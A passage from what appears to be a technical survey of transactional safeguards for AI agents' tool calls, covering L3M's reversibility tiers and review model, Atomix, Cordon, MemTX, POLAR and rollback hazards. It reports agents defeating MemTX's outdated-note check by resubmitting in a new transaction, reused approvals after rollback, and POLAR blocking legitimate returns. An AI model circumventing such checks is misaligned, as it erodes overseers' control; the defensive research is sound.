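The tests of the safety checks are small. The compiler correctly accepted two short valid programs and rejected four with deliberate errors. In ten scripted scenarios with a coding agent written in ETAS, every run completed or stopped where it should. The scripts supplied the model's replies, so these tests show that the checks work as designed but not how a live model would behave under them. The paper's larger figures are for efficiency. The compiler's optimisations cut execution time by 23.2% on programs that didn't wait for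 a model or network, and other settings cut the text sent to the model by 67.8% on 12 synthetic tasks.

### L3M ranks tools by what it can undo

In *L3M*, a paper from Amazon, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) use types mainly to decide which calls need review. They cite a finding that users approve about 93% of permission prompts in the coding assistant Claude Code, so asking about every call provides little oversight. L3M, which they wrote in Lean, is designed to request approval only for calls that could do lasting damage.

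An L3M tool can reach the outside world only through a fixed set of interfaces, such as one for changing files and another for web requests. Each interface has an effect class. From strongest to weakest, the classes are read-only, reversible, agent-reversible (the agent can restore its own state, but others may have seen the change) and irreversible. A tool gets the weakest class among the interfaces it uses, so one irreversible interface makes the whole tool irreversible. The class determines the tool's tier, which is jail for read-only tools, tame for reversible ones, feral for agent-reversible ones and wild for irreversible ones.

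There is one exception. L3M represents permissions as tokens, which can limit what an interface reaches, for example to certain websites. If tokens limit every interface a tool uses, the tool is at worst tame, because a person approved its reach in advance. The fourth tool in this table is an invented combination:

| Tool | Weakest effect | Do tokens limit every interface? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
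| count the TODO comments in a folder | read-only | yes | jail |
| change a file | reversible | yes | tame |
| push code to an approved server | irreversible | yes | tame |
| read a file, then run a query on a remote database | irreversible | no | wild |
| run a shell command | irreversible | no | wild |

A shell is a tool that runs any command the agent types, from listing files to deleting them. L3M computes the tier from the interface, before the command is available, so the tier has to account for the most harmful command the shell could run. L3M's ordinary shell has no network access, but it is still wild because L3M can neither undo its commands nor limit them in advance. So by default, every shell call goes to review, even a harmless search for the word TODO.

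In a review, a second model reads the call and the agent's reason for it. It can suggest a safer tool, such as a file search that needs no review. If the two models still disagree after a limited exchange, a person decides. In the tests, about 90% of shell calls were eventually judged safe, 6% led to a safer alternative, and 2.4% would have gone to a person. Each review added about 2.6 model calls and typically 8.6 seconds.

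L3M asks for proof when an interface claims to be reversible. The interface must come with an undo for each operation $o$, and a proof that the undo restores the state $s$ from before:

$$\text{apply}(o, s) = s' \;\Rightarrow\; \text{apply}(\text{reverse}(o), s') = s$$

Suppose an operation changes a balance in a file from 100 to 70. Its reverse writes 100 only if the balance is still 70. If another program has since changed the balance to 40, the reverse does not run, which avoids restoring an old balance over somebody else's withdrawal. The proof covers a model of the file, so users still have to trust that the real file system behaves the same way. L3M provides no such guarantee for effects outside the machine, and a crash can leave the same gap between an action and its record as in Temporal.

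The tiers would be a poor guide to what a retryable plan may contain, because some tame tools have irreversible effects. By L3M's rule, a payment tool that only sent web requests to a bank's approved address would apparently be tame, and the agent could call it twice without review. Approving the address restricts where the agent can send payment requests, but not how many it can send. The effect classes are more useful, because a framework could allow read-only and reversible tools in plans and hold back irreversible ones, whatever tokens the agent has.

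### What to do about the shell

With the two-type design, a shell would have type `Command -> World Text`, and the compiler would reject any plan that used it, even to list files. Putting the shell in `Plan` instead would let a plan delete files. The type is the same for every command, so an agent that does most of its work through a shell gains little from finer distinctions in the types of its other tools.

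L3M's designers would replace the shell with narrower tools where possible, and they measured what that costs. They gave the same model, Claude Opus 5, three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at the command line:

| Setup | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only tools that need no review | 27.0% |

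Without the shell, L3M kept about two thirds of its success rate, a substantial loss that a more fully developed set of narrow tools might reduce. L3M also lets an agent write new tools in Lean that can reach only what the agent already could, which raised that success rate from 24.3% to 27.0%. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap between L3M and Claude Code to L3M being untuned.

TACIT runs an external command only if it is on a list. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the types don't cover these commands, so the guarantee then depends on which commands are listed. Their examples of safe entries are `git diff`, which shows changes, and `sbt`, which builds Scala programs. `sbt` is a doubtful choice, since the L3M paper points out that build instructions can themselves run code. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical.

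A sandbox can also make some commands safe to repeat. L3M can run a step in a container (an isolated environment) with no network and only a new output folder to write to. That interface is tame, so if the plan fails, the software can throw the folder away and run the step again. Such a step could reasonably have a `Plan` type. It could compile or test code, but it couldn't send a payment.

### Who labels the tools?

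A type checker assumes that the types declared for a program's external operations are correct. It treats `readInvoice` as safe to repeat only because somebody gave that operation a `Plan` type. If the supplier's server emails a reminder each time the invoice is read, the type is wrong and the compiler can't detect the error. Haskell has the same limit, but its basic input and output operations are few and rarely change, while an agent's tools often run on other companies' servers. TACIT has a similar weak point inside its own libraries, where a programmer can mark code that uses unsafe features as `@assumeSafe` and takes responsibility for proving that it is safe.

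L3M reduces the number of labels people have to write. They classify the interfaces, of which the paper lists 25 principal ones, and L3M works out the tier of every tool built on them. A tool may be declared less reversible than its interfaces allow, but L3M will not start if a tool is declared more reversible. L3M treats an unclassified interface as irreversible and unlimited, a cautious default like Haskell's.

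For TACIT, the labelling is part of writing a typed version of each tool. The shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the airline and retail tools took a few hundred lines each. Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents can draft these definitions for people to review. But the definitions mirror the tools' existing descriptions one for one, so if a description omits the fact that a cancellation is final, the typed version will too.

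L3M's derived labels are harder to get wrong, but they describe how a tool accesses outside systems, not what it does there. Checking a price and paying an invoice may both be web requests to the same bank, so L3M would give them the same class. To separate them, someone who knows the bank's service has to give each its own type, as with `readInvoice` and `pay`.

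## What happens when an agent's calls are held until commit or undone afterwards?

Once somebody has labelled `readInvoice` as safe to repeat and `pay` as final, the software around an agent no longer has to keep `pay` out of a plan. It can hold the call and release it when the rest of the plan has succeeded. Atomix, built by Mohammadi and colleagues, does this for calls that can't be undone. Other systems make all calls immediately and try to reverse them if the plan fails.

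### How Atomix treats each kind of call

Suppose an agent reserves a hotel room and a flight, writes the itinerary to a file, and emails the traveller a confirmation. Atomix sits between the agent and its tools, and it handles each call according to its effect class:

| Effect class | Example | When the tool runs | What the agent gets back | After an abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | reserve a hotel room | immediately | the hotel's real reply | Atomix cancels the reservation |
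| Bufferable | write a local file | at commit | a note that the write is staged | Atomix discards the write |
| Irreversible | send an email | at commit | a note that the email is queued | Atomix discards the email |

If the flight turns out to be full, Atomix cancels the room and discards the unsent email. The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee, and anyone who looked at its bookings before the cancellation saw the reservation.

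A programmer leaves each tool unchanged and writes an adapter for it. The adapter is code that names the resource a call touches, the call's effect class and idempotency key, and the action that reverses the call, if there is one. The prototype's 20 adapters average about 17 lines.

Atomix resembles xCalls, but it has no irrevocable mode to fall back on for calls that it can neither delay nor reverse.

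### When a transaction may commit

Before a transaction can commit, the orchestrator (the software that runs the agents) has to seal it, declaring that the list of everything the transaction has read and changed is complete. The orchestrator does this after every call in the transaction has returned or been cancelled. If a tool reports another effect later, Atomix aborts the transaction, because it can't check a list that is still growing.

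A sealed transaction may still have to wait for other agents. Atomix gives transactions numbers that fix their order. Let $R(T)$ be the set of resources on transaction $T$'s list, and $e(T)$ the highest number attached to anything on that list. Each resource $r$ has a frontier, which the orchestrator raises to a number $e$ only after every transaction below $e$ that touches $r$ has committed or aborted. Then $T$ may commit only if

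$$\text{frontier}(r) \geq e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in R(T)$$

Suppose agent A, with number 5, is cancelling an order while agent B, with number 6, is changing the order's delivery address and has queued an email to the customer. B finishes first, but the order's frontier is still 5, so B waits. A commits the cancellation, and the orchestrator raises the frontier to 6. It is now B's turn, but Atomix also keeps a version number for each resource, and the order's version has changed since B read it. Atomix aborts B, discards the queued email and runs B again, and B then finds that the order has been cancelled.

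The version check does the same job as validation in STM. Without it, B would have waited its turn and then committed an address change to an order that no longer existed. In a simulation with four agents working on the same orders, Mohammadi and colleagues counted no violations in 100 runs with the full system, and almost five per run when they removed the version check.

Since each resource has its own frontier, agents that work on different orders don't delay each other. With 64 agents on separate orders, a single lock for everything made each task wait about 2.4 seconds, while Atomix added no waiting. But Atomix only works if the orchestrator moves the frontiers correctly. All 200 test transactions committed out of order when Mohammadi and colleagues made it raise a frontier too early, and all 200 waited forever when it never raised one.

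### A placeholder instead of an answer

Atomix returns "queued" as a placeholder for an email because the mail server hasn't received anything yet. This does no harm for a confirmation email, since the agent doesn't need the server's reply. Reserving an item in one of several warehouses also works if the service accepts cancellations. The call then counts as reversible, so it runs immediately and the agent learns which warehouse has the item.

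An irreversible call is a problem when the agent needs its result to continue. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket and needs the booking reference to order an airport transfer, it can't use a placeholder. The programmer could end the transaction at the purchase and start another for the transfer, but then the ticket is final before anyone knows whether the rest of the trip will work.

Payments can go into an optional fourth class, for services that accept idempotency keys and can report the outcome of a request. Atomix makes these calls immediately and needs no code to reverse them. The agent gets a real receipt, and a retry can't charge the card twice. However, by the paper's abort rules, an aborted plan would presumably leave the payment in place. The key doesn't prevent a mistaken payment, only a repeated one, as with the missile base that recognised `salvo-1`.

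### Five hundred emails that should not go out

To test the hold on irreversible calls, Mohammadi and colleagues used a workflow that ends in an email and made the transaction abort in five ways: a tool failed, the agent chose a different plan, a value it had read went out of date, a final check rejected the result, or a call timed out. They ran 100 trials of each for every method, so each method should have withheld the email 500 times. The messages went to a real mail and web endpoint that recorded them permanently.

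| Method | How it treats the email | Wrongly sent |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | holds it until commit | 0 of 500 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | uses separate code for preparing, confirming and cancelling | 0 of 500 |
| Locks, log and rollback | holds it by a rule written for that tool | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix with the wrong label | treats it as something other than irreversible | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Checkpoint replay | sends it again when it replays the steps | 200 of 500 (40%) |
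| Saga | sends it, then tries to compensate | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| No transactions | sends it | 500 of 500 (100%) |

Every method also sent all 500 emails it was supposed to send, so the three with no leaks didn't avoid them by blocking everything.

The percentages mostly reflect how many kinds of failure caused leaks, rather than how often leaks would happen in practice. In the detailed results, each method leaked either every time or never for a given cause. The saga leaked for four of the five causes, all except the final check, which gives 80%. Checkpoint replay leaked after tool failures and timeouts, which gives 40%. Both methods would leak much more often than these averages if most of a company's aborts came from timeouts, and much less often if most came from a final check. The more durable finding is that compensation can't take back an email the saga has already sent, whichever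 of these causes led to the abort.

The two other methods without leaks are as safe as Atomix here, so its advantage over them is that it takes less effort. Mohammadi and colleagues count about 50 lines of code per tool for try-confirm-cancel and about 30 for locks with a log. They add that both methods leak if nobody writes the special code for email, but their detailed results support this only for try-confirm-cancel. In a test where an agent pursued several plans and kept one, try-confirm-cancel let the discarded plans' emails go out, while locks with a log let out none.

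### What a wrong label costs

Atomix sent 60% of the forbidden emails once the email tool had the wrong effect class. The hold never applied, so the messages went out before the abort, much as they would have without Atomix. A separate test tried several mistakes in the adapters, with 200 trials of each:

| Mistake in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| names too many resources | no errors, but more waiting |
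| names too few resources | 66 conflicting changes committed |
| gives the wrong effect class | 17 irreversible effects leaked |
| has no code to reverse the action | 35 effects left behind, with an alert |

Giving a tool the wrong class caused far fewer leaks here than in the email test, so neither figure can serve as a general rate. In both tests, Atomix didn't detect the error. It raises an alert when it tries to reverse an action and has no code to do so, but it can't detect that a tool labelled "reversible" sends emails.

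For the same reason, it is safer for a programmer to mislabel a reversible call as irreversible than the reverse. The agent gets a placeholder instead of an answer, and its task may fail, but the call isn't sent before commit. L3M's rule of treating an unclassified interface as irreversible would therefore suit Atomix well.

A correctly labeled call can also have the wrong content. An email that states the wrong amount, for example, will be held until commit and then sent with the error. Mohammadi and colleagues submitted 22 transactions that broke the application's own rules, and Atomix committed all 22. It committed none of them once they added a check of those rules just before the commit.

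### How many tasks survive faults

Holding calls back is only useful if the agent can still finish its work. To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on tasks from τ-bench retail, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated shop's customers, and injected faults into its tool calls. Some faults occurred before the tool ran, some after it ran but before the agent got the reply, and some while the system was reversing an earlier call. Others were timeouts and duplicate deliveries. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unfinished repairs.

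| Method | No faults (10 tasks) | 10% of calls (30 tasks) | 30% of calls (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| Saga | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| Locks, log and rollback | 60% | 33% | 3% |
| No transactions | 50% | 27% | 0% |

At the highest fault rate, most methods almost never succeeded. Atomix completed 17 tasks there and checkpoint replay completed 16, which is not a statistically significant difference. The difference was also not significant in a larger comparison of 114 runs at the 10% rate, where Atomix succeeded 59% of the time and checkpoint replay 54%. The samples are small. Atomix appears to do better with a few faults than with none, which must be due to chance or a difference between the tasks.

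Results were similar on two other benchmarks at the 30% rate. On WebArena, where GPT-5 operated websites, Atomix reached 57% and checkpoint replay 53%. On OSWorld, where Claude Sonnet 4 operated a desktop computer, both methods reached 37%. The WebArena runs used only ten different tasks, and the OSWorld runs only seven.

So checkpoint replay, which restores a saved state and tries again, completes tasks about as well as Atomix, but its retries affect the outside world differently. A harder simulation combined four agents, two contested orders, faults, and a final confirmation that nobody could undo. At the 30% fault rate, 65% of Atomix's runs ended without a conflict, a leak or a duplicate, compared with 25% for checkpoint replay. Three other methods, including try-confirm-cancel, came within three percentage points of Atomix.

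The benefit also depends on the kind of fault. In a test with lost replies only, at a 10% rate, Atomix succeeded in 63% of tasks and the agent without transactions in 30%. With duplicate deliveries only, the agent without transactions did slightly better, at 73% against 67%. A lost reply led the agent to pay Acme twice, so the first result is encouraging for payments, though each figure again comes from 30 tasks.

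Mohammadi and colleagues wrote all the competing methods themselves inside one test program, so the table compares mechanisms rather than products such as Temporal or LangGraph. They also chose the fault rates to stress the methods. An independent benchmark may eventually give a better comparison. *UndoBench* (2026) pairs 36 business workflows with 36 fault scenarios, including a charge that succeeds but whose reply is lost, to measure an agent's ability to recover separately from its ability to do the task.

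### Two irreversible calls in one transaction

Suppose a plan makes two irreversible payments, $400 to Acme and then $900 to a second supplier. The programmer has put them in one transaction because they settle a single contract. At commit, Atomix releases the payments one after the other. Acme's bank accepts the first, but the second supplier has closed its account, so the second payment fails however often Atomix retries it. Atomix can then neither complete the transaction nor undo the first payment.

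Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit and say that no software above the tools can prevent it. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which call succeeded and which failed so that a person can deal with it. The same problem arises in xCalls with two deferred actions and in a saga with two pivots.

The services have to cooperate to solve this problem. If each bank could promise to make a payment and then wait for confirmation, Atomix could collect both promises before confirming either. A card hold works roughly like this, but ordinary mail servers and most web services don't support such a two-step process.

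Mohammadi and colleagues also tested crashes by stopping the prototype at four points around an effect, 50 times each. It never duplicated an effect, but it lost the effect in all 100 trials where it was stopped before the effect had run. The tests covered one program with a local database, and the paper doesn't claim that each effect happens exactly once when the system runs on several machines.

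### Cordon checks where a message came from

Atomix checks whether the data is current and the earlier work is complete. A message can pass both checks even if the agent should never have written it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also queues outside effects until commit, but checks the whole chain of steps that led to them.

In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that contain an API key, a secret that gives programs access to a service. The agent summarises the logs, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message to its team. Each call is normal for this work, but the message derives from the summary, which derives from a file containing the key. Cordon records these links as the agent works, so it can block the message at commit even if the text no longer contains the key in its original form.

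Cordon puts changes to files in a private copy that the agent can read, and moves them to the real folder only at commit. This makes some irrevocable actions harmless. For example, if an agent's cleanup command deletes more files than Cordon's policy allows, Cordon discards the recorded deletions and the real files remain in place.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 45 workflows, each leading to a forbidden effect. Without protection, the agent committed the effect in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as sandboxes and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 before the commit, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The team built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules are meant to catch, including mass deletion and messages derived from secrets, so the result shows that the rules work in the cases they were written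 for.

Cordon slowed workflows moderately when a person approved every request, from an average of 25.6 seconds to 31.4. When the person rejected the risky requests, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the run ended sooner. On subsets of two standard benchmarks without planted risks, the agent scored no worse with Cordon, going from 87.5% to 90% on τ-bench and staying at 100% on Terminal-Bench.

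When work on files failed, Cordon undid the failed step in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue in all 15 trials. Resetting the folder with Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences behind, and the agent could never continue. When the reset also deleted untracked files, the agent could continue in 12 trials.

Outside effects get no such recovery. If Cordon crashes when it may already have sent a message, it resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves a record for somebody to investigate. Temporal by default repeats an activity whose result it never recorded, so it could pay the Acme invoice twice, whereas Cordon could leave it unpaid.

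### MemTX refuses to act on drafts

Agents increasingly keep notes in a memory that other agents can read. Suppose one agent notes that order 841 qualifies for a refund, and another reads the note and pays. If the note was only a first impression that the first agent later corrects, the refund is the same kind of mistake as in the example with an old `n` and a new `k`.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a new note as a draft. Before committing it as a belief, the system checks that the note's source is reliable enough, that the note hasn't expired, and that it doesn't contradict a better or newer note or depend on a withdrawn one. While a relevant transaction has pending drafts, MemTX blocks any irreversible call and returns the reason. The agent can then commit or drop the note and retry the call.

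The advantage of a refusal over a placeholder is that the agent knows that nothing has happened, and it gets the real answer when the call goes through. But the call then takes effect immediately, so if a later step in the plan fails, the refund has already been paid. MemTX would at most record it as an effect that leaked.

The test suite has 60 cases with a trap in them and 30 ordinary ones, so a method that blocked everything would fail. Li and colleagues tested MemTX on five models against eight other methods, including their own version of Cordon. MemTX completed between 76% and 96% of the cases and came first on four models. On the strongest model, GPT-5.5, a version of Cordon extended to withdraw notes completed 78% to MemTX's 76%, a statistical tie.

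The two differed again on a second suite of 56 harder cases, where MemTX scored 93% and the extended Cordon 77% on GPT-5.5. In 24 further refund episodes, MemTX led to no harmful refunds on any model, while plain Cordon allowed harm in 29% to 50% of episodes. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to Cordon, because the cases involve corrupted memory and Cordon was designed to control tool calls.

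It is less clear how much of this is due to refusing irreversible calls. Removing the refusals made no visible difference on the 90 cases, but without them MemTX failed every hard case in which an agent acts after an outdated note. MemTX also has a stricter rule that lets the agent act outside only if its memory contains at least one note that has passed all the checks for that purpose. The main experiments never used this rule. When Li and colleagues applied it to every transaction in separate runs, with a memory full of notes that hadn't yet passed, agents failed 13 to 17 more of the 56 hard cases. The rule is also weaker than it sounds, because the approved note may have nothing to do with the action.

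Agents can defeat MemTX's check for outdated notes by retrying. MemTX correctly rejects an outdated note because a newer one arrived after the transaction began, but the agent then submits the same note in a new transaction. This time the newer note was already there, so the old one no longer counts as late, and MemTX chooses between them by the authority of their sources. On three of the five models, agents defeated the check this way under all nine methods. They kept the old result when they started over, whereas a Haskell transaction recalculates its result from fresh values.

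### Acting first and repairing later

Holding calls until commit involves placeholders, waiting and refusals. A system that makes every call immediately avoids all three, provided it can repair any damage afterwards.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for undoing an agent's actions afterwards. They argued that people find it hard to judge code before it runs and much easier to judge what it did, so a person should look at the result and press "undo" if it is wrong. Their system, GoEX, runs an agent's actions this way. If the agent posts a Slack message by mistake, the system can delete it. If the agent deletes an email, the system can restore it from a copy it made beforehand.

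Patil and colleagues recognized that an email can't be undone once it has been sent. For such actions they proposed limiting the damage in advance, for instance by letting the agent read a user's email but not send any. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account. These limits protect the user by preventing the action altogether. GoEX could either forbid an agent to send email or let it send email with no way to undo it, whereas a queue holds the email and sends it once the rest of the task has succeeded.

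*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to plans that several agents carry out together. In a travel plan, for example, if the flight reservation fails, the system cancels the hotel and train reservations.

SagaLLM adds a record of which steps depend on which. If a traffic jam delays one guest on the way to a wedding, the system can replan only the errands affected by the delay. It also keeps the record outside the model's conversation, so a compensation doesn't depend on the model's memory of the booking. Separate agents with a narrow view of the task check important steps, because Chang and Geng don't trust a model to find its own errors.

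SagaLLM says that a failed plan returns the system to its original state. This holds only if every step has a compensation that really reverses it, and some steps have none. In Mohammadi and colleagues' test, for example, a saga leaked 400 emails. The test used a plain saga rather than SagaLLM, but a dependency record could not have brought the emails back.

Acting first and undoing later may work better for repairs to cloud services, since software can often restore the configuration it has changed. STRATUS, a 2025 multi-agent system for such repairs, has a property its makers call transactional no-regression. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, compares this property to a rollback mechanism and cautions that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

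A system can choose between holding and undoing for each call in a plan. Atomix reserves the hotel room immediately and cancels it if necessary, as SagaLLM would, and holds only the email until commit. Sagas do worse than Atomix in the email test because they can't treat the last step differently.

### A plan that can only go forward

The non-refundable ticket is still a problem. The agent can't delay the purchase, because it needs the booking reference, and can't undo it afterwards. An STM system would make the transaction irrevocable at this point. The following is an inference from STM about what that step could mean for an agent, not a design from any of these papers.

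```
room   = reserve_hotel("Lyon")        # can be cancelled
hold   = hold_on_card(600)            # can be released
become_irrevocable()
ticket = buy_flight(key = "trip-88")  # final
book_transfer(ticket.reference)       # repeat or replace
```

At `become_irrevocable`, the framework would complete every step that could still stop the trip. It would reread the fare and dates, check that the manager has approved them, and drop any competing plan, such as the one for Turin. It would also store the key `trip-88` where a return to an earlier checkpoint can't erase it. If any of these steps failed, the framework could cancel the room, release the money and start again, because nothing final would have happened yet.

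After the purchase, the framework would no longer let the agent abandon the plan or the user rewind it. If the airline's reply got lost, the framework would repeat the request with the same key. If the transfer company had no cars, the agent would have to find a taxi or ask a person for help. Here an agent has an advantage over an ordinary saga, which can only repeat the step its programmer wrote. But while a framework can prevent the agent from going back, it can't guarantee that the model will find a way to finish.

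Cordon comes closest to this among the systems above. Once it releases an effect, it stops treating the effect as something it can roll back, and keeps a record for audit or compensation. But this changes only the effect's status. The agent can still drop the rest of the plan, which could leave the traveller with a ticket and no transfer.

The framework would also have to limit what it removes from the agent's memory. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) runs each stage of a data analysis as a transaction and keeps failed attempts out of the agent's memory. On one group of tasks, this raised the score from 78.3% to 90%. Forgetting is safe there because a failed attempt has changed only the agent's own workspace. If a failed attempt included buying the ticket, an agent that forgot the purchase might well buy another ticket.

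An irrevocable plan would hold up other agents for longer than an irrevocable memory transaction holds up other threads. The framework would have to lock the fare approval and the travel budget to keep them from changing during the plan, and two such plans that shared a budget would have to take turns, like irrevocable transactions in STM. The locks would stay in place while the model ran. When Mohammadi and colleagues put a real call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, fast model, between reading and writing, a lock on the whole workflow blocked every other agent for about 700 milliseconds per call. A programmer would therefore want as much of the model's reasoning as possible to finish before the plan becomes irrevocable.

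## Where does the comparison between transactions and agents break down?

A framework can lock a travel budget that its own agents share, but it can't lock an airline's fares. This problem doesn't arise in Harris and colleagues' 2005 paper, which covers only threads that share memory in one process. The paper leaves out storage systems, databases and distributed systems, where agents do most of their work.

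### Changes that no log records

In Haskell, every change to a `TVar` goes through the STM system, so validation can't miss a conflict. An agent's software can't observe every change. Suppose an agent reads that a supplier has 12 pumps in stock, and another customer then buys ten of them by phone. The agent's log still contains the 12, and the software receives no notice of the sale. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that checking for outdated values requires a complete list of what a transaction has touched. Atomix builds that list from calls that pass through its adapters, so the list would not include the phone sale.

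The agent can ask the supplier again just before ordering, as the wrapper in *Verified Tool Calls* checks the actual state before it repeats a call. This catches the phone sale if the supplier has recorded it. But another customer can still buy the last two pumps between the answer and the order. STM has no such gap because it validates and commits in one indivisible step. The agent can close the gap only if the supplier cooperates, for example by reserving the pumps. He and Yu rely on a general form of reservation, in which an outside party signs a promise to keep a particular value unchanged until the agent's transaction is safely stored.

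He and Yu also prove that no amount of checking is enough without new information from outside. Suppose a supplier's safety certificate is valid on Monday and revoked on Tuesday, but news of the revocation hasn't arrived. The agent's software receives the same messages on both days, so if it makes the same random choices, it acts the same way. If there is any chance that it places the order on Monday, there is also a chance that it wrongly places the order on Tuesday. It can rule out a wrong order only by never ordering in this situation.

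### Calls that an agent makes in order to learn

A Haskell transaction doesn't need outside calls because ordinary code can fetch the data first and put it in `TVar`s. An agent often can't fetch its data in advance, because each result determines what it needs to look up next. To find out why a parcel is late, it reads the order to learn the carrier, asks the carrier which depot has the parcel, and then looks up that depot's notices. A ban on all outside calls would prevent even the first of these steps.

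It is more useful to classify effects by whether anyone can recover from them. A retryable plan could then look up the parcel and reserve a replacement, as long as the reservation can be cancelled, but it couldn't ship the replacement. AgentRewind, which Li describes, is more cautious. It can rewind an agent's context and files, but it treats every external call as irreversible and replays the answers from its log. This prevents repeated effects, but a rewound agent would presumably see the depot's old notice even if the parcel had since moved.

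Dividing actions into recoverable and irrecoverable is also too coarse. Nobody can take back the agent's email asking the customer whether the parcel has arrived, but sending it twice does little harm. A $400 payment would be in the same category, even though making it twice would do much more harm.

### Reversibility by degrees

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give calls a score from 0 to 1 for how well somebody could undo them. A person who knows the business first writes down how to reverse each tool that changes something. Tools that only read get no score. The entries fall into five tiers, where $w$ is the person's confidence in the entry:

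| How the effect can be undone | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| another tool reverses it exactly | switch a setting on, then off | $w$ |
| it can be reversed under some condition | change the bags on a reservation | $w$ if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| it can be reversed at a cost | change a flight and pay the fare difference | $w \times (1 - \text{loss})$ |
| it uses something up | spend a single-use certificate | 0 |
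| it reaches somebody outside the system | email a certificate to a customer | 0 |

Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps $\pi$ that would undo the proposed calls, and gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

Suppose an agent plans to change a customer's bags and then the flight. The bag change scores 0.99. The flight change has a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, so it scores 0.855, and so does the plan. POLAR allows the plan because the threshold is 0.80. If the agent adds an emailed certificate, the plan's score drops to 0 and POLAR blocks it.

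The conditional tier handles cases that the fixed labels in Atomix and L3M cannot. A hotel booking with free cancellation until 6 p.m. is reversible at noon but not at 7 p.m. POLAR rebuilds the current state at every turn, so the same call can get different scores at different times. But it checks the condition before the call, and the condition may no longer hold when someone needs to undo it. If the agent books the room at 5:55 and discovers its mistake at 6:10, the call will have scored well even though free cancellation has ended. Scoring by the weakest step also hides costs that add up. Twenty flight changes get the same score as one, even though the customer pays the fare difference twenty times.

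Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. The table shows how much blocking low-scoring calls changed the average task score, which runs from 0 to 1:

| Business | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Nemotron-9B | Gemini Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
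| Airline | +0.111 | +0.182 | +0.110 | +0.109 | −0.073 | −0.119 |
| Shop | −0.100 | +0.029 | −0.033 | −0.026 | −0.242 | −0.209 |
| Phone company | +0.038 | +0.053 | −0.053 | 0.000 | +0.020 | −0.060 |

Only eight of the 18 scores improved. On the airline tasks, the four weaker agents gained and the two stronger ones lost. On the shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked 150 of its attempts to return delivered items and 103 of its attempts to exchange them, because those actions have effects outside the system. But customers often have good reason to want a return even though it is irreversible, and Kang and colleagues think that refusing these requests plausibly explains the losses. POLAR can also ask the customer to confirm, which seems a better fit for returns, but Kang and colleagues withheld the results for that mode because their saved records conflicted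 with the figures they had submitted.

The graded scores may have contributed little to the airline gains. Kang and colleagues also ran a version that accepted only exact reversals. The airline's list contains no such reversals, so this version blocked nearly every change. It improved Qwen3-8B's task score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. A weak agent may do better when it can't change bookings. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown an advantage over blanket refusal, and that task scores don't measure prevented harm. A graded score could still help a framework decide which calls to hold until commit, but they didn't test that use.

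### A second run that differs from the first

A model may write a different plan each time it starts from the same point. Temporal's replay doesn't allow such differences, but STM does because an aborted run leaves no effects. An agent can start afresh like an STM transaction if its first run only read data, but not if it has already paid Acme, because its new plan must take the payment into account.

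Two runs of an agent can diverge in ways that are hard to notice. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of how rollback affects agents, gives the example of a decision based on "the current timestamp". If the agent doesn't record the actual time, the same words refer to a later time after a rollback. The agent could then decide that an invoice it had judged on time is overdue. Runs can also diverge when the task leaves out details, because the agent may fill them in differently each time.

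Ding and colleagues warn that a rollback can also restore a permission the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves one payment of up to $500, and the agent uses the approval to pay Acme $400. If the user restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the approval looks unused, and the agent might use it again to pay someone else $500. Acme's idempotency key can't prevent this, because the second payment is a different request. In STM, the approval and the payment would both be changes to memory, so an abort would undo both.

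The record that Zheng and colleagues propose, which a restore doesn't erase, would therefore have to include used permissions as well as completed calls. *Safe to Resume?* also recommends a durable record of effects, among other safeguards, because reordering payments and checkpoints wasn't enough in its tests.

### What an agent remembers of a failed attempt

When a Haskell transaction ends in an exception, the exception can pass values that the transaction read to code outside it, but only after the system has validated them. When an agent's attempt fails, the record of it normally stays in the agent's conversation with no such check. That record can keep the agent from trying again to book a flight it found full, but it may also contain conclusions that are no longer true. In one of He and Yu's examples, an agent notes "order placed" before the database has confirmed the order, and the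 database then aborts the transaction. An agent that relies on this note won't order again, and the goods will never arrive.

He and Yu's remedy resembles the record FoundationDB's guide recommends. The database stores a receipt in the same transaction as the order, and the agent's note takes effect only if the receipt exists.

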